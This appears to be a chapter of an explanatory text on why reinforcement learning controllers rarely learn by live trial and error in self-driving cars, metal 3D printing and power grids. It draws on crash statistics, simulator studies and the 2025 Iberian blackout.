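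Two deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles is about 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.7, which easily includes the national figure of 1.09. The national figure also isn't quite comparable, because it counts each death once however many vehicles were in the crash. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the areas they studied were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. Having two rather than six is encouraging, but a fleet with exactly the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

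This record reflects the whole system, including the remote staff who give the cars extra information in unusual situations. Waymo tests each software release against acceptance criteria before putting it into service, and the mileage combines many releases. The record shows that a carefully tested driverless system can be much safer than the average driver on these streets, but not that a policy could safely have learned to drive there by trying uncertain actions.

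### Trial and error in simulated traffic

Developers can move the trial and error into a simulator, where crashes do no harm. The surrounding traffic is harder to simulate than the car's own motion, because other drivers react to what the car does. One approach is self-play, in which the policy also drives all the other vehicles.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes the basic setup, in which up to 64 agents per scenario share one policy but choose their own actions. They learn with PPO, which needs a lot of fresh data, but this matters less in a fast simulator. At first the agents crash often. As the policy improves, the traffic around each agent also drives better, and *TerraZero* (2026) points out that this produces progressively harder interactions without anyone designing them.

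*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) trained a policy in this way over 1.6 billion km. Its simulator, Gigaflow, can generate 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Within the simulator, the trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) expresses the same result as a distance of more than 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road.

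These two figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, so 42 years of driving is about 7.2 million km. Gigaflow could cover Waymo's entire driverless mileage in about two and a half days, and its own 1.6 billion km in a little over nine. At the human crash rate, those 1.6 billion km would include about 200 serious crashes. A simulator can therefore supply enough rare events to learn from, provided it produces them at all.

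Gigaflow varies the reward weights from agent to agent during training and gives them to the policy as an input, so a single network can drive in many styles. The policy was trained without human driving data, yet it achieved the best results to date on three independent driving benchmarks. It also outperformed earlier methods in scenarios recorded from real traffic. This is the strongest evidence that a policy trained by self-play learns something more general than how to drive among copies of itself. However, recordings are a limited test because they can't show how the recorded drivers would have responded to a different manoeuvre.

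Gigaflow's figure of three million km per failure comes from traffic made up of its own policy, so it does not measure how often the policy would crash among people. The distance is far longer than the two figures for human drivers in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, which reports that US drivers average about 800,000 km per police-reported crash and that one estimate for San Francisco is a crash every 24,800 km.

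The result may also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports work towards reproducing it with PufferDrive, another fast simulator, but the policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. This suggests that self-play needs more than a fast simulator to reach that level. It does not show that the original figure is wrong, because the researchers made major changes to the training. Their longer-term goal is to put such a policy on the road in Tartu, Estonia.

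### From lists of positions to camera images

Photorealistic simulators such as CARLA are too slow for learning on this scale. Fast simulators gain much of their speed by leaving out detail. They typically give the policy the positions of nearby road users directly, while a real car has to estimate them from its sensors.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) deals with this in two stages. First, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning from the numerical description of the scene. In the second stage, which uses a method called DAgger, a student policy that receives only images drives in the simulated traffic, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student gets into. A student that only copied recordings of good driving would rarely see how to recover from its own errors, because good drivers rarely make them. With DAgger, if the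 student drifts towards the kerb, the teacher's action shows it how to steer back.

According to the paper, this needs far less experience than self-play reinforcement learning directly from images, probably because the student gets a recommended action at every step, whereas a reward may come long after the action that earned it. The teacher still needs reinforcement learning, but it does not have to learn to interpret images at the same time.

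The researchers then adapted the student to real images and tested it in simulation and on real-world benchmarks. Good results on the benchmarks show that the policy can handle real sensor data. They are weaker evidence that it can drive among people, because no one on a real road has to react to its choices in these tests.

### Does simulated traffic leave out what matters?

Even if a simulator can provide billions of kilometres of driving, more simulation may not provide the kind of experience that is missing. This is the main objection to doing all exploration in simulation and none on the road.

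Self-play had many of its best-known successes in games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a policy that no opponent can exploit is a good policy against anyone. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* notes that driving is probably not such a game. Drivers usually benefit from cooperating, and cooperation depends on shared conventions. Suppose two cars meet on a hill too narrow for both. Copies of one policy might settle on the rule that the car going downhill goes first, though the opposite rule would work just as perfectly among them. If local drivers follow the opposite rule, the policy will drive downhill straight at them, and further self-play would only strengthen this habit.

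*SPACeR* (2025) raises the same problem in general terms. It says that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, so it rewards the policy partly for behaving like a separate model of human driving. An earlier method, human-regularised PPO, uses a small amount of recorded driving for the same purpose, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also adds a little human data to self-play. *TerraZero* argues that human-regularised PPO ties the policy to the recorded behaviour when self-play might find something better. That is a real drawback for skills such as emergency braking, where a computer may well outperform people. The objection seems weaker for conventions, because self-play cannot discover which rule the local drivers follow.

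Simulated road users can also move unrealistically. According to *SHRED* (2026), pedestrians and cyclists in Gigaflow follow the same dynamics as cars, so a simulated pedestrian cannot step sideways off a kerb. This matters because crashes with pedestrians and cyclists make up about 15% of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts for human drivers. *SHRED* trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together and gives each type its own dynamics, rewards and goals.

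Other people's mistakes may be harder to reproduce in simulation. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. One driver appears to have reversed into a Waymo twice on purpose, and a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out before it had stopped. Self-play agents that lose reward when they crash learn to avoid most such behaviour, so as simulated traffic becomes more competent, it contains fewer of the careless and hostile drivers that a real car meets. Designers can add such drivers back to the simulation, but only the kinds they think of.

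A reward can also miss harm that the car causes indirectly. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to go around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so a reward that counted only the car's own collisions would not have penalized it for stopping there. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police records do not count vehicles that nothing touched.

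More simulated driving reduces the errors that come from too little practice, but no amount of it prepares a policy for an event that the simulator never produces. Gigaflow's results therefore support the narrower claim that a policy can acquire most of its driving skill without exploring on real roads. Developers still need to drive cars among people to find out what the simulator lacks, but those cars can follow a policy that has already passed its tests and record what happens around them.

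## Why can metal 3D printers not experiment freely while they print?

A metal 3D printer's sensors measure light and heat at the surface, but many faults lie inside the metal, where engineers find them only after the print has finished. Pores and warping are far more common than serious car crashes, so a learning controller would have plenty of failures to learn from if it could detect them. A failed experiment usually ruins a part without injuring anyone, but aircraft makers and hospitals use printed parts, so a hidden fault can do harm later.

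### How heat makes a part and spoils it

Most of the research concerns laser powder bed fusion (LPBF). A blade spreads a thin layer of metal powder over a platform, and a laser traces the part's cross-section, melting the powder in a small puddle called the melt pool. The pool solidifies and fuses with the metal below as the beam moves on. The platform then drops by one layer, and the cycle repeats. In *Multi-scale closed-loop melt pool control for LPBF via policy optimization*, a study from ETH Zurich, Lin, Zuliani and colleagues (2026) used layers 0.03 mm thick, a beam 0.08 mm wide and a scan speed of 800 mm per second.

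The controller can change the laser power and, on some machines, the scan speed or the waiting time between layers. It monitors the melt pool with a camera or a pyrometer, a sensor that estimates temperature from emitted light. The ETH controller updates the power 50,000 times a second, and the beam moves 0.016 mm between updates.

Too little energy leaves pores where the powder has not fused, and too much opens a deep cavity filled with metal vapour, called a keyhole, which can leave large pores behind (Vagenas, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Process Control in Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing*, University of Sheffield thesis). Steep temperature differences also build up stress, which can bend or crack the part. The blade may hit a part that bends upwards by more than the thickness of a layer (Kavas, Balta and colleagues, 2025, *Layer-to-layer Closed-loop Switched Heating and Cooling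 Control*). When layers are 0.03 mm thick, even a very slight bend can cause a collision.

The right laser power depends on the part's shape. At the end of a scan line, the laser turns back alongside metal it has just heated. Loose powder under an overhang carries heat away less well than solid metal. Heat also builds up from layer to layer. In Vagenas's simulations at constant power, the average layer temperature of a broad plate rose by 10 K over 25 layers and then levelled off. In a thin wall, it rose by 115 K over 200 layers. A power setting that suits the bottom of a part may therefore be too high further up, and may fail on another part.

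### What a trial costs

Vagenas trained SAC, the off-policy method from the soft-arm experiment, to choose the laser power for each layer of a simulated thin wall 35 layers high. SAC needed about 4,550 layers, or 130 walls, to learn to hold one temperature, and about 44,800 layers, or 1,280 walls, to learn to follow a target that changed with height.

On a real printer, the laser would need only 0.05 seconds to scan each of these layers, so most of the time would go on spreading powder and letting the part cool. Vagenas's simulation allows five seconds per layer for this, while Kavas and colleagues cite experiments in which one steel needed at least 40 seconds between layers to prevent overheating. The longer training run would take about two and a half days at five seconds per layer, or three weeks at 40.

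Three weeks of machine time is expensive but not out of the question for a policy that a factory would use for years, and the printer can usually reuse unmelted powder. The bigger problem is that exploration can ruin parts. If the learner tries a bad power setting in layer 100 and causes a serious fault, the operator may have to scrap the whole part, including the 99 layers below.

The learner may not even detect that the setting was bad. To measure porosity, Lin and colleagues had to take each finished part off its platform, cut it, embed it in resin, polish it and examine it under a microscope. A reward based on such an inspection would arrive long after the print and would be of little help in identifying which command caused a pore, since even the small 35-layer wall would involve 87,500 power commands at the ETH printer's update rate.

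Researchers therefore usually reward the controller for keeping a temperature or melt-pool signal close to a target. This reward is available immediately, but a high reward does not guarantee a good part. An earlier controller by Kavas and colleagues, which did not use reinforcement learning, held the temperature between layers steady by adjusting only the laser power. When an overhanging part began to overheat, the controller cut the power so far that some of the powder did not fuse. Their newer controller can also wait longer between layers, which keeps the power in a usable range but slows the print.

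### Policies trained in simulation

For these reasons, most researchers train in simulation. Mattera, Manoli and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Integration of reinforcement learning in robotic additive manufacturing control* and found that most studies are done entirely in simulation. Most also deal with planning the tool's path or choosing settings. Only a small but growing group tries to control the melt pool, the shape of the deposited metal or the temperature during the print.

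Simulation can make the task easier than it would be on a real printer. *Thermal Control of Laser Powder Bed Fusion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a policy in a simplified model of heat conduction. The policy received temperature images of a cross-section through the melt pool, but a camera on a real printer cannot see inside the metal.

Vagenas's thin-wall results should be read with similar caution. With the changing target, the learned policy's average error was about 2 K, compared with 59 K for a PID controller, a standard industrial controller that responds to the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. But the policy received the current layer's height as an input, and the target changed at the same heights in every training run, so it could learn to anticipate the changes. The PID controller could respond only after an error appeared. With a fixed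 target, the gap was much smaller, 0.65 K against 3.24 K. The simulation also had no sensor noise.

Park, Chen and Mishra, in *Real-Time Melt Pool Homogenization Through Geometry-Informed Control in Laser Powder Bed Fusion*, trained a policy in a simulator, then used it on a live print. They fitted the simulator to camera data from real prints. The policy distinguishes only eight situations, defined by four ranges of melt-pool size and whether the beam is about to turn, and picks one of 16 power levels between 200 and 280 W for each. With only 128 values to learn, training settled after about 100 simulated layers, and the whole run took 17 seconds of computing.

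The researchers then printed a shape that was not used in training, with narrow channels that tend to overheat. Compared with constant power, the policy reduced the average error in melt-pool size by 30% and its variation by 36%. In the simulator, on the training shape, the reductions were 37% and 39%. The simulator had not captured the overheating in the channels properly, but the policy still lowered the power there because it was responding to the camera.

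A conventional controller that combined PID feedback with a power plan calculated for that particular shape did equally well. It cut the error by 32% and the variation by 35%. Calculating a plan took about 340 seconds for a single layer's scan pattern. The learned policy needed no new calculation, so its advantage is convenience when shapes change often. The printed surface looked more even, but Park and colleagues did not measure the part's mechanical properties.

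### One calibration layer at ETH Zurich

Lin and colleagues tuned their controller by policy gradient, which repeatedly shifts a controller's parameters in the direction that improves its average score. They calculated this direction from the equations of a heat model instead of estimating it from trials, as many reinforcement learning programs must, so they needed at most a few hundred updates.

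Their full design has two control loops. One uses the pyrometer to adjust the power within a layer, and the other uses measurements from finished layers to plan the power for the next one. They tested the design in simulation on 729 versions of the model, in which three physical properties differed by up to 20% from their assumed values. Over six layers, the average temperature stayed within about 20 K of the 1,500 K target after the initial heating. With the first loop alone, the error grew as heat built up from layer to layer.

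The real printer could not run this design, because it could not update the layer plan while the faster loop was running. Lin and colleagues call this a common limitation of existing machines, and Mattera and colleagues likewise list closed commercial platforms among the main barriers to industrial use. The researchers replaced the changing plan with a fixed base power $u^f$. They also removed the step that clips the power to its permitted range, partly because clipping to a narrow band had left too much powder unfused. What remained was a proportional–integral controller:

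$$u_k = u^f + K_p e_k + K_i\,\Delta t \sum_{i=0}^{k} e_i$$

Here $e_k$ is the gap between the target and the measured signal, and $\Delta t$ is the time between updates. The second term responds to the present error and the third to errors that persist. The only numbers that had to be learned were $u^f$, $K_p$ and $K_i$.

To calibrate the heat model, the researchers printed one layer at a constant 150 W. They then searched 10,800 combinations of five physical properties for the one that best reproduced the pyrometer signal. During tuning, they varied these properties at random by up to 5% so that the controller would tolerate errors in the model. The score penalised power outside 140 to 210 W and, in most versions, abrupt power changes.

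They compared the result with a controller that members of the same group had tuned by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next. The printed parts were wedges of 150 layers, with a target signal of 80 mV:

| Controller | Mean tracking error | Mean power violation | Worst power violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, main version | 6.47 mV | 9.44 W | 99.03 W |
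| Policy gradient, heavier penalties | 7.11 mV | 7.39 W | 66.92 W |
| Bayesian optimisation | 6.70 mV | 17.99 W | 76.62 W |
| Constant 150 W | 15.57 mV | 0 W | 0 W |

The main version's tracking error was 3.4% lower than that of the older Bayesian-optimisation controller. The error varied by about 5 mV within each print, so the two tracked the target about equally well. The main version's mean violation of the permitted power range was 47.5% lower, but the older controller had been tuned without a penalty for leaving that range. The main version's worst violation was larger, at 99 W, which is more than the width of the range. Heavier penalties brought the worst violation below the older controller's but made tracking worse. None of the seven versions beat the older controller on both tracking error and worst violation.

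The experiment shows that a controller tuned with data from a single printed layer can match an established one on a real machine. However, the part printed at constant power was much less porous (0.33%) than those printed with the Bayesian-optimisation controller (5.52%) and with a policy-gradient version that used different penalties from those in the table (2.84%). Lin and colleagues attribute the pores in their own parts to a penalty that is no more severe for too little power than for too much. The constant-power part had other faults, including a tip that swelled beyond its intended outline. Still, a reward based only on a steady pyrometer signal would have given the densest part the worst score.

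The prints also showed an unplanned benefit. Without the penalty on abrupt changes, the power oscillated two to four thousand times a second, and the swelling at the start of scan lines almost disappeared. Lin and colleagues do not know why, though they suggest that the oscillation affects the flow of the molten metal. Their heat model leaves out this flow, so training in the simulator could not have rewarded the oscillation for reducing the swelling. This is a good reason to do some experiments on the machine, despite their cost.

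### Limiting what the learner may try

If a policy is to explore on a real printer, one precaution is to limit how far it can change the power at each step. Vagenas and Panoutsos (2025), in *Constrained reinforcement learning for advanced control in powder bed fusion*, build such a limit into the last stage of the policy. If the power for the last layer was $u_k$ and the policy proposes $v$ for the next, the printer receives

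$$u_{k+1} = u_k + b\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\kappa\,(v-u_k)}{b}\Big)$$

The function $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so the power cannot change by more than $b$, even when an untrained policy makes random proposals. Lagrangian methods, which add a penalty for violations to the reward, do not guarantee such a limit during training. The setting $\kappa$ controls how strongly the formula compresses the proposals.

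Vagenas and Panoutsos tested the method only in simulation, on a wall of 15 layers. Without a limit on how much the power could change per layer, the average temperature error was 0.4 K across ten training runs. With a limit of 1 W, the best of ten runs had an error of 2.2 K, and with 0.2 W the best had 3.7 K. The limits may increase the error by more than these figures suggest, because the constrained figures are from the best runs and the unconstrained figure is an average. The 1 W limit should not have increased the error at all, because the unconstrained policy never changed the power by that much. The limit still allowed that policy, but the learner failed to find it.

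The guarantee also covers only the power commands, so a part can overheat even when every command stays within the limit. A tight limit makes overheating more likely because the controller cannot reduce the power quickly. In terms of the small plant from the first section, this weaker control shrinks the recoverable set.

In *Bridging simulation and practice in additive manufacturing*, Vagenas, Boone and Panoutsos (2025) came closer to exploring on a machine. They used electron beam melting, which uses an electron beam in a vacuum instead of a laser. They built 12 real parts of 856 layers each, half of them with overhangs, and varied the beam's dwell time at random between 160 and 200 milliseconds. An infrared camera recorded the size of the melt pool. They trained neural networks to predict this size from the layer number and dwell time, then trained the reinforcement learning policy on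 those predictions.

The machine made random choices over more than 10,000 layers, all within its normal operating window. But the policy never controlled a print, and the researchers describe the work as a step before deployment. The networks have no data on dwell times outside that window or on other shapes, so their predictions for those cases would be unreliable.

### A laser that did learn by trial and error

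Park and colleagues state that it is not feasible to learn the best control strategy directly on the physical machine. In *Reinforcement Learning on Reconfigurable Hardware*, Masinelli, Rajani and colleagues (2025) trained a policy directly on the machine for a related task, laser welding. The policy ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and started with no model or simulator. Each trial was a single line on a stainless steel plate, which lasted 0.8 seconds and used 80 power commands. The power was random in the first 25 trials, then SAC updated the policy between lines.

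On sandblasted steel, the policy outscored the best constant power within 40 trials and eventually scored 22.6% higher. On brushed steel and on plates with both finishes, it needed about 200 trials and ended up scoring about 7% higher. These trials amounted to between about half a minute and three minutes of actual welding. Cross-sections of the plate with both finishes showed that the policy's welds were wider and deeper than those made at constant power and had no keyholes. Constant power is a fairly weak baseline because it cannot adapt when the surface changes along the line.

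Several features of the task made these trials practical. A bad weld wasted only a 4 cm strip of plate, and the power could only range from 25 to 100 W. The reward was the amount of laser light reflected from the weld, which the sensor measured immediately, so the researchers did not have to wait for an inspection. They also did not need a more elaborate reward, because reflection peaks just before a keyhole forms, and a policy that maximises it therefore moves towards the largest stable weld.

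This task did not differ from printing in control speed. The policy gave a new command every 0.5 mm along the weld, about as often as Park and colleagues' policy did along its scan lines (every 0.4 mm). The chip calculated each command in 3.54 microseconds, which would be fast enough even for the ETH printer's update rate.

The claim that laser-control policies cannot learn on the machine is therefore too broad. Park and colleagues' own policy needed only about 100 layers, or just over an hour of printing at 40 seconds per layer, and its power was limited to 200 to 280 W. It might well have learned on scrap parts. Such training seems most promising for control along a single scan line, where the sensor responds at once and a failure does little damage. However, a bare plate has no powder, overhangs or previously printed layers, so a policy trained on one would learn nothing about the 115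 K temperature rise as heat builds up in a thin wall.

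## Why can a power grid not be used for trial and error?

A controller for a welding laser can learn by trial and error on scrap steel, but a country has only one power grid, and people use it all the time. A bad action can cut off power to millions of people within seconds. Operators also run the grid with enough margin that most failures do no harm, so its records contain few of the dangerous situations that a controller most needs to learn about.

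### What operators control, and the N-1 rule

Operators of a high-voltage transmission grid must keep supply equal to demand, voltages within a safe range, and the power on every line low enough that the line doesn't overheat. An overheated line can sag dangerously close to the ground, so it is often better to disconnect it (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*).

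Operators can tell power stations to produce more or less, which is expensive because it disrupts the owners' plans. They can also, at almost no cost, switch lines on and off or change which lines, generators and customers connect to each other inside a substation. To adjust voltage, they change the settings of generators and transformers, or connect devices that absorb or supply reactive power. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

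Power divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics, so operators cannot send it along a chosen line. If one line fails, its share moves to the others. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the failure of any single element.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 MW. If the city uses 240 MW, each line carries 80 MW. If one line fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each. When protection equipment disconnects one of them, the last line must carry all 240 MW, so it is disconnected too and the city loses power. Under the N-1 rule, the three lines may therefore carry only 200 MW in total.

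A grid can be within all its limits and still be one failure away from a blackout, which resembles the difference between the safe set and the recoverable set. A dangerous experiment can therefore look harmless. If the city uses 180 MW and a learner switches off one line as an experiment, the other two carry 90 MW each. No limit is broken, and the learner's reward may hardly change. But a line failure would now black out the city, and such failures are so rare that the learner would probably repeat the experiment many times before one occurred.

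### How a voltage fault spread across Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from the European association of transmission operators, this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before led to such a cascade in continental Europe.

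The sequence of events in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) starts at 12:32:57, when plants near Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. They had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and one second later 928 MW in five provinces. Each loss further reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage, which made more generators disconnect to protect themselves. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

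The first three losses came to about 2,000 MW, or 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The automatic emergency plans did not help. They disconnect customers, which helps when there is too little generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

The investigators found no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less when their output fell. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Spain also allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, close to the voltage at which generators disconnect.

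Some of the operators' actions contributed, although they were reasonable at the time. Earlier that day, power had begun to oscillate across the grid. The operators damped the oscillations, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. The voltage had at times been too low during the oscillations, so they had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and switching in the rest by hand took longer than the cascade.

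A reinforcement learning agent would struggle to learn from such a sequence. A reward for stopping oscillations would have scored the damping measures highly, but the harm came only later, in combination with faults in equipment that the operators did not control.

The blackout is also a reason for faster automatic control, since the reactors might have helped if they had been switched automatically. However, a simple rule could connect a reactor when the voltage is too high, without reinforcement learning, and ENTSO-E describes the solutions it recommends as already technically feasible.

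### What live training would involve

An untrained policy acts more or less at random. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) tried random switching on three simulated grids, which stayed up for an average of 8 minutes, 3.5 hours and 66 minutes. In a simulator the next attempt can start at once, but after the Iberian blackout, power took 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 hours in Spain. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that people considered even this a masterstroke given the scale of the failure.

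A bad action can be hard to undo even before a blackout. In *MARL2GRID-TR* (2026), Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues note that early random switching often leads to states from which the simulated grid cannot recover. After a switch, the simulator makes the policy wait before using the same equipment again, because real operators also wait to protect the equipment. During that wait, an overload may disconnect a line.

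Live training would also take too long. In one experiment, PPO needed about 10 million steps to learn to adjust generators on a simulated grid with 118 substations. At five minutes a step, that many steps would take about 95 years on a single real grid.

Waiting for dangerous states to occur naturally would not help much. Twenty years of operation contain about 2.1 million five-minute steps, and in that time Europe had one blackout as severe as the Iberian one. Records at five-minute intervals could miss the cascade, which lasted less than half a minute. The records also contain mostly cautious actions, since operators who follow the N-1 rule avoid the switching that would reveal where the grid fails.

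Some experiments on a real grid would do almost no harm, but they would teach a learner mainly about quiet periods, when the grid hardly needs a better controller. For example, operators adjust generator voltages every day, and a learner could vary these settings slightly on a quiet afternoon.

### How many switching options there are

Grid operators most want help with switching, because it is cheap and conventional optimisation methods cannot search all the options on a large grid. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of ways to rearrange a substation. Each substation in its simulated grids has two separate busbars, each a metal bar that connects the lines, generators and loads (groups of customers) attached to it.

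Take a substation with 4 lines, 2 generators and 1 load. With two choices for each of the seven elements, there are $2^7 = 128$ arrangements. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, which leaves $2^6 = 64$. In $2^3 = 8$ of these, all four lines are on the same busbar. One of the eight is the normal arrangement, with everything connected together, and the other seven cut off a generator or the load from the rest of the grid. That leaves 56 useful ways to split the substation. The formula subtracts one more:

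$$2^{4+2+1-1} - 2^{2+1} - 1 = 2^6 - 2^3 - 1 = 55$$

The later MARL2GRID-TR benchmark gives 63 options for the same substation, because it excludes only the present arrangement. The difference hardly matters for learning, since each additional element roughly doubles the number under both counts. The largest substations in both benchmarks have more than 65,000 options. Trying every option at one of them, at a rate of one every five minutes, would take about seven and a half months, and each result would apply only to the demand and weather at the time of that trial.

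### How well policies run a simulated grid

Much of the research grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, which used a small test grid with 14 nodes. RTE also released Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competitions. RL2Grid uses it to compare standard algorithms on the same tasks.

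In RL2Grid, a policy has to keep a grid running for a month, in five-minute steps. Demand and renewable output vary, lines go out of service for maintenance, and in some versions an "opponent" disconnects lines without warning. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it. The run ends when the grid fails to meet demand or splits into separate parts. The reward combines survival, spare capacity on the lines and costs.

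To make switching easier to learn, the researchers simulated the available actions for 72 hours and ranked them by how long the grid survived. At the easiest level, policies for the smallest grid choose among the top 50 of 209 actions. The researchers then tested three model-free algorithms, PPO, SAC and DQN. DQN learns a value for each possible action. They also tried two rules based on what human operators do. The "idle" rule lets the policy act only when at least one line reaches 95% of its capacity. The "recovery" rule also returns the substations to their original arrangement during calm periods.

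The results for PPO, as the average share of the month that the grid survived, were:

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule also raised DQN from 7% to 86% and SAC from 17% to 56%. The policies that used the rules made these gains with fewer training steps, because the rules slowed the simulation and every run had the same limit of 48 hours of computing. More computing might improve all the scores, but 28% of a month is about eight days, far from what a real grid needs.

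Adding safety constraints made the results worse. In one set of tasks, the policy had to keep the accumulated number of line overloads and resulting disconnections below a limit, as in a CMDP. A version of PPO that penalised violations struggled to run even the smallest grid, and it violated the overload limits more severely than the unconstrained policies did. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constrained problem was too hard for the algorithm to optimise. They tested only one constrained algorithm, so the result does not show that constraints are harmful in general.

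MARL2GRID-TR divides the grid among several learning agents, much as real operators divide it into zones. On two years of test data for the smallest grid, a multi-agent version of PPO kept the grid running for 79% of the time on average, compared with 38% for a single PPO policy, 19% for the best constrained policy and 18% for doing nothing. Constrained policies did show promising results on the constraints themselves this time, although a grid that fails early also has less time to accumulate overloads.

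The idle rule, which was very useful in RL2Grid, cut the agents' survival to about 20%. Marchesini and colleagues think it gave the agents too few chances to practise switching together. On the grid with 118 substations, multi-agent PPO failed completely at switching. Actions that relieved lines in one zone often overloaded lines far away, and an agent that saw only its own zone could not easily learn that its actions caused those overloads.

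Adjusting generators was easier, although it is the more expensive way to reduce the load on a line. On the same large grid, a single PPO policy kept the grid running for 67% of a week and multi-agent PPO for 58%, compared with 29% for doing nothing. The number of possible adjustments grows only in proportion to the number of generators and batteries, and small changes in output usually have small effects.

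Dogoulis and Cordy have made progress on switching by adding a neural network that predicts how heavily loaded the worst line will be after each possible action. The policy chooses among the actions with the lowest predicted loads, and acts only when the grid is close to its limits. In week-long tests, the method kept the smallest grid running to the end of every run. It kept the largest grid running for 36 hours on average, compared with 9 hours for plain PPO and 60 hours for a specialised program adapted from a competition winner.

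These figures do not estimate how often a real grid would fail. In Dogoulis and Cordy's largest test, the opponent could disconnect three lines at once, which is harsher than the N-1 rule. In other ways the simulations are too lenient. Random line failures do not test whether the grid would survive the loss of each element in turn, and MARL2GRID-TR lists an explicit N-1 test among its missing features. Its simulator also omits fast changes and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment, so it probably could not have reproduced the Iberian cascade.

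### A voltage controller for New England's grid

Voltage control gave better results in an earlier study with ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in the north-eastern United States. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two of the operators' main worries: that the model used for training would be wrong and that the grid would change after training.

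In the first test, policies were trained on models with errors in the lines' impedance, which is how strongly a line opposes alternating current. In the hardest case, every line's impedance had a random error of up to 20%. The policies were then tested on the correct models of two smaller grids, with 14 and 200 buses (connection points). On the 200-bus grid, a policy trained with the errors still performed almost as well as possible and usually corrected the voltage with a single action. The errors had more effect when the policy also had to reduce energy losses.

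The second test used a model of New England's grid, simplified from about 21,000 buses to 1,200. The researchers trained a SAC policy on 20 selected outages of one or two elements, then tested it on 10 outages not used in training. The policy corrected the voltage in one step in all 5,000 test scenarios.

The evidence is too narrow to support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that such policies are suitable for managing real grids. They tested the policy only in simulation and did not test impedance errors on the New England model. The task was also easier than in RL2Grid, since each scenario involved correcting one set of voltages, whereas the effects of a switching policy's actions carry forward through a month of operation. Good performance with wrong impedances also does not show that a policy can handle generators that disconnect when they should not, as happened in Spain.

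### What runs in control rooms

Reinforcement learning has reached at least one control centre. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a SAC prototype at the electricity company of Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. It exchanges data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and can propose an action in under 20 milliseconds. The policy learned mainly offline, with periodic training on newer data. Its performance was assessed in numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. The prototype shows that such software can work with live data, but not that operators let it explore or that its actions improved the real voltages.

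Chubu Electric Power Grid in Japan has used artificial intelligence for voltage control in the Nagano region since 16 May 2023 (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026, *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*). This is the clearest example of a learned controller in regular use, although it was not trained by reinforcement learning. Before then, solar power had made voltages in the region fluctuate more. Operators set generator voltages for the most severe conditions and left most of the adjustment to transformers and reactive power devices, so this equipment was wearing out faster.

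The company took a year of grid data and calculated the best settings for generators, transformers and other devices. It then trained its models to reproduce those settings from the data. In operation, the models receive live data and suggest settings to the operators. Training needs no exploration because the calculation supplies the best settings for each example. The models may still be unreliable in conditions unlike those of that year.

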